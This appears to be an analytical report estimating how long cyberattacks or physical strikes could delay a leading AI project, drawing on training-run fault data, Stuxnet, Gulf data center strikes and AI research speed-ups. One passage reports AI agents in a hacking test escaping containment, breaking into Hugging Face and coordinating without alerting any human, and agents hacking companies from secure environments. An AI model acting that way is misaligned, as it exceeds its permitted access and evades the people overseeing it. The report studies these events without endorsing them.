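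Damage that nobody notices can cost more than an outage. Suppose an attack starts to corrupt a training run, the developer notices two months later, and engineers need another week to find the cause. They return to the last version they trust, which dates from before the attack. The run is now two months and one week behind, even though no site closed for a day. In general:

delay to the run = time spent on work that must be redone + time to find and fix the cause

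The whole project would lose less time than this if its other research made progress in the meantime. It could lose more if researchers had relied on the faulty model when choosing their next experiments, because they might have to redo those too.

If a cyberattack damages only one training run, the training time lost can't exceed the length of that run. If a three-month run turned out to be worthless on its last day, the developer would lose three months of training, plus the time it took to find the fault.

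### How training runs survive ordinary faults

Large training runs already break down many times a day. A run uses thousands of chips working in step, so one failed chip can stop them all. Developers save the model regularly, so after a failure they can replace the faulty machine and resume from the last saved version.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so the interruptions took up less than five and a half days.

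Developers have since spent most of the time in other large runs on useful training. ByteDance, a Chinese company, reported 97% useful time over a three-month job (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). Meta reported 95% to 97% on twice as many GPUs as it used for Llama 3 (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Google achieved 93% for Gemini 2.5, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

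| Training run | Scale | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | About 16,000 GPUs | More than 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 chips | 93% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, older recovery method | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, newer recovery method | About 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

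The last two rows show that developers can't take this resilience for granted. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. With the older method, the whole system takes up to ten minutes to recover after each failure, so a run that needed 60 days of useful training would take about 136 days. With the newer method, most of the machines keep working while the affected group restarts, and the same run would take 75 days.

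Google can keep a run going in a similar way. It spread Gemini 2.5's training over several data centers, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that loses only tens of seconds when part of the hardware fails, then continues at about 97% of its normal rate until that part recovers. This shows that a developer can train a leading model without putting all its chips in one place, though it doesn't prove that the run could have survived the loss of a whole data center. Meta's 100,000-GPU design links nearby buildings, so an outage across the whole area could still stop a run.

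Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, is the fault most like hidden sabotage. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), it now happens regularly in large training runs, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. A single faulty machine can spoil the whole model because all the machines pool their results.

Developers usually find such faults within days. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the damage affected only 32 of the model's two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the machines behind one fault. When a fault does produce an error message, engineers typically detect it in about a minute and locate it within 15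 minutes.

Google also replays training steps when it suspects corruption. It replayed about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and only 6% of those replays found a real hardware fault. Google therefore repeated about 16 good steps for every bad one it caught, which added very little time to the run.

These figures make it hard to believe that a cyberattack could cause a long delay just by crashing a training run. They are weaker evidence about an attacker that tries to avoid detection. Such an attacker could design faults to pass the developer's tests and could hit every site at once, which ordinary chip failures rarely do. Engineers may also have to check the whole system before restarting, whereas after an ordinary fault they can trust the parts that didn't fail. None of the published figures show how long that check would take.

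### What Stuxnet did to Iran's enrichment

Stuxnet is the best-studied case of cyber sabotage against a strategic program, and its attackers tried to avoid detection. The United States and Israel developed it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010.

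Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from five years to no delay. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in an article opposing a new cyber campaign against Iran that the first estimates were three to five years and later ones were "a matter of months". The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, according to PBS's *Obama Intensified Cyberwar Against Iranian Nuclear Program* (2012). Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the 2009 version may have benefited Iran on balance.

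The analysts were partly measuring different things. The administration estimated the delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons, whereas many of the skeptics looked at how much uranium Iran enriched. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues worked, found that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*. The institute also wrote that the attack did not stop "or even delay" the buildup of low-enriched uranium, according to Iran Times' *Stuxnet hit 'significant'*. Both findings can be true because a plant can expand more slowly than planned and still produce more each month.

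Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the period of the Stuxnet attacks, according to international inspectors' figures cited by the Cato Institute. Skeptics take this as evidence that Stuxnet did little, but whether they are right depends on how much Iran would have produced without the attacks.

If Iran would have produced 150 kilograms a month without Stuxnet and instead produced 120 for a year, it lost 360 kilograms, or 2.4 months of output at the higher rate. If it would have produced 120 anyway, it lost nothing. The inspectors' figures are consistent with both possibilities. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who revealed much of the operation, said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges.

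Stuxnet was one of several things slowing Iran down. Albright and colleagues note that this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Iran was having trouble buying parts and was probably suffering from other Israeli and American sabotage.

The estimate of 18 months to two years may cover more than Stuxnet. In the PBS account, it applies to the "sabotage program", which included several versions of the worm, but Sanger applied it to the code alone in the WGBH interview. The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks* reports that some experts inside the government doubted the figure because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

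A delay of months to Iran's program is therefore plausible, and two years is possible if the total includes several attacks and their side effects. Neither figure carries over directly to AI. Stuxnet physically destroyed centrifuges, which Iran had in limited supply, whereas most attacks on a training run would leave the chips intact. Stuxnet also took years to plan, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), so an attacker in a race that will be over in six months would need to have preparations already in place.

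Iran's response is more relevant to AI. Aanonsen writes that managers at Natanz were convinced human error was to blame, and Sanger says that Iran fired people and took centrifuges offline while it looked for the cause. The institute's report adds that Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, probably to limit further damage. An AI developer that stopped its training runs until it was sure they were safe could lose more time to the pause than to the direct damage from the attack.

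Researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks can do much better than this. In Aanonsen's summary, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, so their operations tend to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use. Jason Healey accepts this trade-off, but replies that an attack can hit many systems at once, and that states have held back so far because they weren't "willing to play for higher stakes".

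Maschmeyer's argument better fits the record of past cyberattacks, including Stuxnet, which was powerful but took a long time to prepare. But Healey is right that the record comes from contests in which states had less to lose. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent supremacy within months might take cyber risks that no government has taken before.

### Security and AI hacking ability in 2026

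The delay from an attack also depends on how well the developer is protected, though most of the evidence below concerns theft rather than delay. The most specific public estimate is still Thiergart's, which put most frontier companies at around SL2 or SL3 in May 2025. Perrigo quotes Greg Allen of CSIS, who pointed out that criminal gangs had already broken into the chip company Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. OpenAI told Perrigo that the Gladstone report's claims about the company's security appeared outdated.

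Events in 2026 raised doubts about how much the companies notice on their own systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a hacking test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Center for AI Safety reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in the group behind the attack took part, and that none alerted a human. Anthropic then discovered that its agents had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

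Containing AI systems is a different task from keeping foreign hackers out, but these failures are relevant because the delay from hidden damage depends on how quickly a developer notices it. Hundreds of agents coordinated on OpenAI's systems, and the people running the test didn't realize what the agents were doing. A company that can miss this could also miss a careful intruder, at least for a while.

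AI can now do much of an attacker's work. In the hacking tests of Kimi K3, the best American models completed most of a simulated attack. The Center for AI Safety thinks that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can search thousands of systems for the same weakness, while defenders have to repair the systems one at a time. It cites a report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI can now launch more than twice as many attacks as before.

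This advantage is clearest against targets such as water systems, which have many small sites and few security staff. It may be much smaller against a frontier developer. An attacker that wants to delay one project can't move on to an easier target, and the project can use its own best model to look for weaknesses.

AI may also help the strongest states less than it helps other attackers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies developing elite exploits, the tools that take advantage of software flaws, as the main technical obstacle to highly damaging worms. If AI removes this obstacle, many more groups could do serious damage. But the United States already had such tools in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both used exploits leaked from its National Security Agency, and China is also experienced in cyberattacks. AI will probably let these two states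 make more and faster attempts before it gives them a wholly new kind of attack.

The tests measure whether a model can complete the steps of an attack on a simulated network, but not how long a victim would take to recover, for example by restoring a training run. Better scores are therefore a reason to expect more successful attacks on AI developers, but only weak evidence that each attack would cause a longer delay.

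### A range for a single attack

A single successful cyberattack would probably delay a leading project by a few days to three months, and a delay of less than one month seems more likely than a longer one. This assumes that the project has several sites and keeps good backups of its work.

The low end fits an attack that the developer notices quickly. Training runs recover from ordinary faults in minutes, but engineers would need longer to remove an intruder and check the system. The project would lose a week if they stopped all research for that long, but only about a day if they had to close just one of four sites.

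The high end, a three-month delay, fits an attack that ruins most of a long training run before anyone notices. The rest of the project would also have to depend on that run, so three months is a poor estimate for the typical case. Losing one site in four for six months falls in between, with a delay of three and a half weeks.

An attack could cause a delay of six months or more if it destroyed hard-to-replace equipment at the one site able to do the main run, or if hidden damage spread through several runs and the research based on them. The developer might also choose to stop for much longer than the repairs required. The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that OpenAI had one of its training runs on hold while it worked on safety, so a leading company will sometimes accept a pause even in a race.

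These numbers deserve low confidence because there is no well-documented public case of a state delaying a frontier AI project by cyberattack. They rest instead on hardware faults, a uranium plant, a power station and simple arithmetic. One attack would probably cause a delay of weeks rather than years in most cases, but the number of weeks is less certain. The range also leaves out attacks that fail. If an attack is equally likely to cause a one-month delay or none, the average delay is two weeks, even though neither outcome is a two-week delay.

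The time it takes to notice the damage is the largest unknown. Developers find silent faults in hours or days when nobody is hiding them. If a skilled attacker could keep the damage hidden for six months, the upper end of the range would be much too low.

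## Whether the delay lasts

A project delayed by an attack can get back on schedule only by working faster than it had planned, and it will fall further behind if its new precautions slow it down. The victim's response can therefore matter as much as the attack. This is easiest to see with physical attacks, because their damage is easier to count.

### Why growth erases a loss of chips

Take a country whose computing power for AI triples every year, and call today's stock 1. If an attack destroys half of it but construction continues as planned, the country still adds 2 over the next year, so it ends the year with 2.5 instead of 3. On its original schedule it would have had 2.5 about two months earlier, so it is two months behind. If the attack destroys 90%, the country ends the year with 2.1 and is about four months behind. The general formula is:

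months behind = 12 × ln(planned stock / actual stock) / ln 3

| Time since the attack | Planned stock | Stock after losing half | Months behind | Stock after losing 90% | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 1.23 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 8.0 |
| 12 months | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 24 months | 9 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 1.2 |

The gap closes because an attacker can destroy only the chips that exist today, and the country will add twice that many within a year. The result looks so different from the rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten, that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, because that rule describes a lasting disadvantage. A country that loses 90% of its chips once has a tenth of its planned stock on the day of the attack, and that share rises as new chips arrive.

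A gap in chips differs slightly from a delay in research, because the project also does less work while its stock recovers. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and the project was a year from a milestone, losing half its chips would delay the milestone by about a month and a half, and losing 90% would delay it by about three months. These delays are close to the gaps in the table, so the simple calculation is a reasonable guide.

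### A model of physical attacks

The LessWrong model of attacks on computing power does this calculation in much more detail. Its targets are amounts of "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to match an older AI, effective compute doubles. The model has one target for an AI that can do a top researcher's job and another for superintelligence, and it calculates how much later a country would reach each one after an attack.

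The chip growth forecast comes from Dean, and each country's share comes mostly from Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and overseas data centers. Algorithms improve faster when a project has more computing power, so losing chips also slows software progress.

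The model has three scales of attack:

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50% to 90% of existing computing power, or chip production | Destroying existing chips has very little effect. Attacking production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early |
| Medium | Both together | The peak delay is not much longer, but attacks stay effective until later in AI development |
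| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new computing power that comes online each month | Much longer delays |

An attack on chip production works best years before superintelligence, when most of the chips a project will need don't exist yet. Its effect levels off at about the time powerful AI gives a government a reason to attack, because by then the project has installed most of the chips it needs. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any scenario.

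The maximal attack works because it stops the regrowth. It also amounts to a prolonged war against another nuclear power, with several dozen targets in addition to the new data centers.

### How far the result applies to cyberattacks

Three years is best treated as an upper bound on how long cyber sabotage could delay a project by depriving it of computing power. Most cyberattacks would leave the chips intact, so the victim would regain its computing power as soon as it reopened the site. The bound is too high to be much help in a race where the leader is six months ahead. The more useful finding is that a country can lose nearly all its chips and recover most of its position within a year.

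The bound doesn't cover damage to the research. In the model, a project that loses its chips keeps every algorithm it has discovered. Hidden sabotage might leave a project with false experimental results, and building more data centers would not correct them.

The most important assumption is that construction continues at the old pace. If the country in the earlier example lost half its chips and then built only half as many new ones as planned, its stock after a year would be 1.5 instead of 3. That would put it 7.6 months behind schedule instead of two. With no construction at all, it would be almost 20 months behind. Even a country that lost no chips would fall 4.4 months behind if it halved its construction for a year. An attack that frightened investors away could therefore delay a country longer than one that destroyed half its computing power.

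The LessWrong post concedes that attacks would probably discourage private investors and insurers, but assumes that the government would make up the difference if it considered the project vital. The government could plausibly replace the money, but it couldn't immediately buy chips from a damaged factory or parts with a waiting list of several years.

The victim could also recover faster than the growth example implies by giving its surviving computing power to one project. In the model, the government gives 90% of it to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

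The same response would help against a cyberattack. A company that spends 37% of its computing power on customers could increase its research computing by 59% by cutting them off. Under the square-root rule, its research would go 26% faster, and it would make up a one-month delay in about four months. If the government also doubled the company's total computing power by giving it some from other companies, making up the delay would take less than six weeks.

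But a government can merge projects only once. If it would have done so anyway to win the race, merging after an attack recovers none of the lost time. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has already taken over its competitors' computing power, so it has none left to gain from a merger.

### What happened to the data centers in the Gulf

The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 are the best evidence so far on how long physical repairs take. Amazon's forecasts worsened over time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that on March 3 Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that, about two months after the strikes, the company expected to need several more months.

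In September, Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on two other sites in the Emirates. A second attack may be one reason for the outcome in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the data center there months after the drones did.

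So Gladstone's estimate of six months to a year for a physically damaged data center now looks reasonable, and perhaps optimistic for a site in a war zone. But Amazon said that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world, and by September most had resumed work elsewhere without waiting for the repairs, using backups or data they could still reach.

Customers with no copies outside the region did much worse. Amazon normally divides a region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the standard backup plans failed. In Bahrain, Amazon gave up on recovering anything that customers had not already moved. An AI developer that kept its only copies of a model in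 neighboring buildings would run the same risk.

A large training run is much harder to move than a website because it needs thousands of specialized chips working together. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild, although it notes that training depends less on location than serving users does. The main difficulty would be finding enough spare chips. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the head of a company that works with Amazon stresses that computing capacity is already scarce.

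Amazon kept building after the strikes. It has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and Haranas reports that it announced plans for another $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September announcement. This only partly supports the assumption that construction continues, because Louisiana was not under attack. The Emirates may be a better comparison. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a huge new complex there, but more than a year after the plan became public, nobody had signed a lease, though the attacks may not be the reason.

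### What survived at Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, as Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the strikes added about six months.

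Other estimates of the damage differ as widely as those for Stuxnet. A leaked early American assessment put the setback at only months, while President Trump spoke of "total obliteration". After further attacks in 2026, *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) put the total delay at three to five years. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that officials and nuclear experts thought the program had slowed significantly but survived.

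Much of the disagreement is about whether Iran can still reach its stockpile of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* gives two scenarios for how quickly Iran could produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb, which is only part of the work of building one. Iran would need one to three months if it can still reach the stockpile, and at least six to 12 months if the strikes destroyed or buried it. Both scenarios assume that Iran has thousands of centrifuges hidden elsewhere.

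The uranium is a store of past work, much like an AI developer's saved models, code and research results. An attacker that destroys the equipment but leaves the store intact causes a much shorter delay than one that destroys both. Even if the store is lost, the victim can rebuild it in less time than it first took. In the second scenario, Iran's stockpile returns to its level of November 2020, but Iran replaces enough of the lost uranium for one bomb in perhaps a year, because it already knows how to enrich uranium and has better machines. An AI developer that lost a model would likewise not have to rediscover how to train it.

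But Iran also shows that a delay can last when the victim doesn't rebuild. In May 2026, almost a year after the bombing, the American estimate was still nine months to a year. If Iran had been steadily restoring its capacity, the figure should have fallen. Inspectors have had no access to the most sensitive sites, so the agencies may have missed some repairs, and new attacks began in February. Still, Iran's program was not growing, and its delay did not shrink as it does in the growth example.

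People are harder to replace than machines. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Slattery and colleagues that knowledge can't be bombed, but "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He was referring to Israel's killing of leading Iranian nuclear scientists. A cyberattack leaves an AI project's researchers unharmed, which is another reason to expect a faster recovery than Iran's.

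### Repeated attacks

If one cyberattack causes too short a delay, the attacker can try again. The second attack will usually be harder, because the first reveals a weakness that the victim then fixes. The victim also becomes more alert and looks for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

If the first attack costs the project six weeks and each later one costs half as much as the one before, the delays are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 weeks, and so on. Four attacks cause a delay of just over 11 weeks, and no number of attacks can bring the total to more than 12. In general, if each attack keeps a share *r* of the effect of the one before:

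maximum total delay = first delay / (1 − *r*)

The limit depends heavily on *r*. It is 30 weeks if each attack is 80% as effective as the last, and 60 weeks if each is 90% as effective. Nobody has measured *r* for attacks on AI projects. The attacker needs time to prepare each attempt, so in a short race it may manage only two or three.

The halving assumes that the attacker doesn't improve. In Dean's forecast, American sabotage does more damage as 2027 goes on, because American AI becomes much better at finding new weaknesses. Diminishing returns are therefore a good assumption only when the attacker's abilities are steady, which isn't the case for a leader whose AI is improving every month.

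Physical attacks offer mixed evidence on whether a second round does less than the first. The second strike on Bahrain may have done more harm than the first, since a damaged building is no better protected against a missile than an intact one. In Iran, two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the American estimate. Some analysts told Slattery and colleagues that few major nuclear targets remained that an attacker could destroy easily and safely. But American forces had mostly been attacking conventional military targets, so the unchanged estimate is only weak evidence that a second round does less.

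### The cost of defense

Fixing one flaw may take an afternoon, but protecting a project against a future attack of unknown form slows research far more. The usual measures are to isolate the most important systems and to restrict which employees can use them. Researchers may then have to wait for permission to run an experiment, or do without tools that need an outside connection.

Staff restrictions could slow American companies especially. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and they regard insiders as a serious security risk. They don't estimate how much research time a company would lose by excluding these researchers. If a company barred people who did a tenth of its research, it would run about 10% slower until it replaced them. The slowdown would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

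Defending against sabotage can delay a project as much as the attacks it prevents would have. Suppose a project loses six weeks to an attack, then adopts security that prevents further attacks but slows its research by 10%. If it has 12 months of work left, the slowdown adds 1.3 months, or nearly six weeks. That is about as much delay as all the later attacks in the halving example would have caused, and it brings the attacker's gain from a single attack to almost 12 weeks.

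With three months of work left, the same precautions would delay the project by only ten days. A project close to its milestone therefore has good reason to accept the slowdown, unless installing the new security would interrupt the work. A project several years away would lose more time to a permanent 10% slowdown, but it has time to develop security that interferes less with research.

Physical protection has a similar drawback. According to Brookings, reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses are available but expensive, and they might not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centers anyway. If such sites take longer to build, they slow the growth that would otherwise make up for lost chips. Halving construction for a year causes more than twice the delay of losing half the existing stock,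 so a country could easily lose more time to protection than to an attack.

### Retaliation

An attacker that causes a lasting delay may suffer one too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a state in a race wants to slow only its rival. If China and the United States delay each other by two months, the lead is unchanged and AGI arrives two months later.

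The United States could reply without a cyberattack, by cutting off more of China's access to advanced chips and overseas data centers. Suppose this slowed the whole Chinese project to half speed, which is roughly what Moonshot expects for itself without overseas computing power. Over four months, China would lose two months of progress, enough to cancel the gain from its attack. Over eight months, it would lose four, and the American lead would be two months longer than if China had never attacked.

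This favors the United States, because a trade restriction can keep slowing China down after American engineers have repaired the damage from a cyberattack. But Washington has already imposed many such restrictions. A measure it would have adopted anyway doesn't count as a consequence of the attack.

Some attacks would harm the attacker even if no one retaliated. China relies on imported American-designed chips, so an attack on the factories that make them would also set back its own project. A cyberattack on one American developer would avoid most of this problem.

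Retaliation also requires the victim to know it was attacked. If engineers mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, the attacker faces no retaliation and the project spends nothing on new defenses, but leaves open the weakness the attacker used.

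## How much delay would be enough

To judge whether a delay is long enough, an attacker has to know how far ahead the leader will be when it reaches the milestone. Today's lead is a poor guide to that if the two projects do research at different speeds.

### Why today's lead can mislead

A research-month is the work a project's researchers could do in a month without AI. Suppose the leader is 12 research-months ahead of the follower and 48 short of the milestone, and that AI multiplies the leader's research speed by 8 and the follower's by 4.

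The follower is three months behind today, because it would take that long to reach the leader's current position (12/4). But the leader reaches the milestone in six months (48/8), while the follower has 60 research-months left and needs 15 months (60/4), so it arrives nine months after the leader.

After a two-month delay, the leader would reach the milestone in month 8, still seven months ahead. An attacker that looked only at today's lead would wrongly expect the delay to close most of the gap.

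If the follower also reaches a multiplier of 8, perhaps by stealing the leader's model, it needs only 7.5 months and arrives 1.5 months after the leader. The same two-month delay then puts the follower first by about two weeks.

In general, if the follower is *G* research-months behind and the leader has *R* left:

lead at the milestone = (*G* + *R*) / follower's multiplier − *R* / leader's multiplier

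| Follower's multiplier | Follower arrives in | Lead at the milestone | Lead if an attack delays the leader by two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7.5 | 8 months | 2 months | Tie |
| 8 | 7.5 months | 1.5 months | Follower leads by half a month |

The two-month delay changes the order only if the follower is almost as fast as the leader. A slow follower would do better to speed up its own research. AI 2027 estimates that China could have raised its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's model in early 2026. In the example, a 50% increase would raise the follower's speed from 4 to 6, and it would reach AGI five months sooner.

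Real multipliers change over time, which usually makes the lead grow less than it does here. If the follower went through every stage as fast as the leader did, the lead would stay the same length. It grows only if the follower is slower at the same stage, for example because it has fewer chips. In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027, and the multipliers are 25 and 10. If those held for another four months, the lead would grow to eight months, but in the race ending DeepCent falls only three months behind, presumably because its own AI keeps improving.

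### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The most detailed evidence about a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

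METR's estimate of an approximately twofold speedup is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

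Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version's central estimate was just below two.

METR's figure covers all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it is not a progress multiplier. It can be roughly converted to one by assuming that better algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress, that AI help was negligible at the time, and that AI now speeds up only the algorithms. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If total progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8 to the 0.5 that algorithms used to contribute, raising it to 1.3, which is a multiplier of 2.6. If total progress had instead gone to 1.3 or 3, the multiplier would be about 1.5 or 4.2. In AI 2027, the fictional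 leader's multiplier is 2 to 3 in January 2027.

So Anthropic is probably well short of the example's multiplier of 8. Other companies may be further from it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, though each company defines such thresholds differently.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable assessment of any Chinese company, and tests of released models are slow to reveal a difference in speed. Suppose a Chinese company was six months behind in October 2025, the leader then doubled its speed, and the Chinese company kept its old pace. By October 2026, it would match the leader's work from nine months earlier, so a test would show a nine-month lag. But at its own pace, it would need another 18 months to reach the leader's October 2026 level.

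The 2026 tests can't rule this out. On the same assumptions, the lag in June would have been seven months, and CAISI measured about six months for the model that Z.ai released that month. AISI's finding that the lag in hacking has narrowed suggests instead that the followers have sped up too. Unreleased models make the comparison harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that general acceleration isn't needed to explain the public models' scores, but is needed to explain those of Anthropic's internal models.

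Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. The main reason to doubt that multipliers will go much higher is that AI still does badly at the parts of research that need judgment.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which summarizes two case studies from 2026, likewise argues that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers.

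METR's tests show the same contrast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

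Thomas Kwa, in an analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with, explains why faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

These findings are compatible with METR's doubling. AI can do much of the engineering while people decide what to try, so a multiplier of 2 or 3 is plausible. A multiplier of 25 would require AI that also chooses good experiments.

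Chips could also become a limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views, but that a shortage could still come later. A shortage would probably hurt the follower more, since China has far less computing power. The race would then look like the example with multipliers of 8 and 4, and a two-month delay would not change the order. If good AI matters more than chips, a follower with a copy of the leader's model could nearly match the leader's speed, and the same delay could decide who arrives first.

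### Overtaking the leader

Hardly anyone recommends sabotage as a way to win from behind. Scott Alexander and Thiergart both raise the possibility, but as a danger.

This is the only purpose with an exact threshold. The delay must be longer than the lead at the milestone plus any delay that the follower suffers in return. But the follower can't know that lead in advance. In the example above, the follower needs a delay of more than nine months if its multiplier stays at 4, and just over six weeks if it reaches 8. A follower can misjudge both its own future speed and the leader's, so it might risk retaliation for a delay that is too short.

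It also has to overtake every other American project, and the second American company is probably no more than a few months behind the first.

### Cutting the lead below what dominance requires

A follower that can't win might still stop the leader from getting far enough ahead to dominate it. This purpose is the closest to the original argument for MAIM, and Delaney also treats the capability gap as what matters. Sabotage has to delay the leader by more than its lead at the milestone minus the lead it needs for dominance.

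Nobody knows how long a lead is needed for dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has to be 60 research-months ahead, or five years of research without AI. If AI makes research 5 times faster, that takes a lead of 12 months. At 25 times faster it takes 2.4 months, and at 250 times about a week.

A follower facing a six-month lead would therefore have no need to attack at a multiplier of 5, because the leader isn't far enough ahead to dominate. At a multiplier of 25, the follower would need to delay the leader by more than 3.6 months, and at 250, by almost the full six months. A short delay is less useful when acceleration is faster, because a smaller remaining lead is enough for the leader to dominate.

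That conclusion depends on research being the slow step. Mazarr expects the validation and manufacture of new technology to take years, and a high multiplier wouldn't shorten that very much. If the leader needed five months to put a new weapon into service, however quickly its AI had designed it, a follower six months behind could keep up by causing a delay of just over one month. (The five months are also only an illustration.)

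Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. With a decisive advantage, the leader would almost certainly get its way in a conflict but might still lose cities to its rival's remaining weapons. An overwhelming advantage would let it win with negligible losses. A leader that wanted an overwhelming advantage before acting would need a longer lead, so a shorter delay might be enough to keep it from acting.

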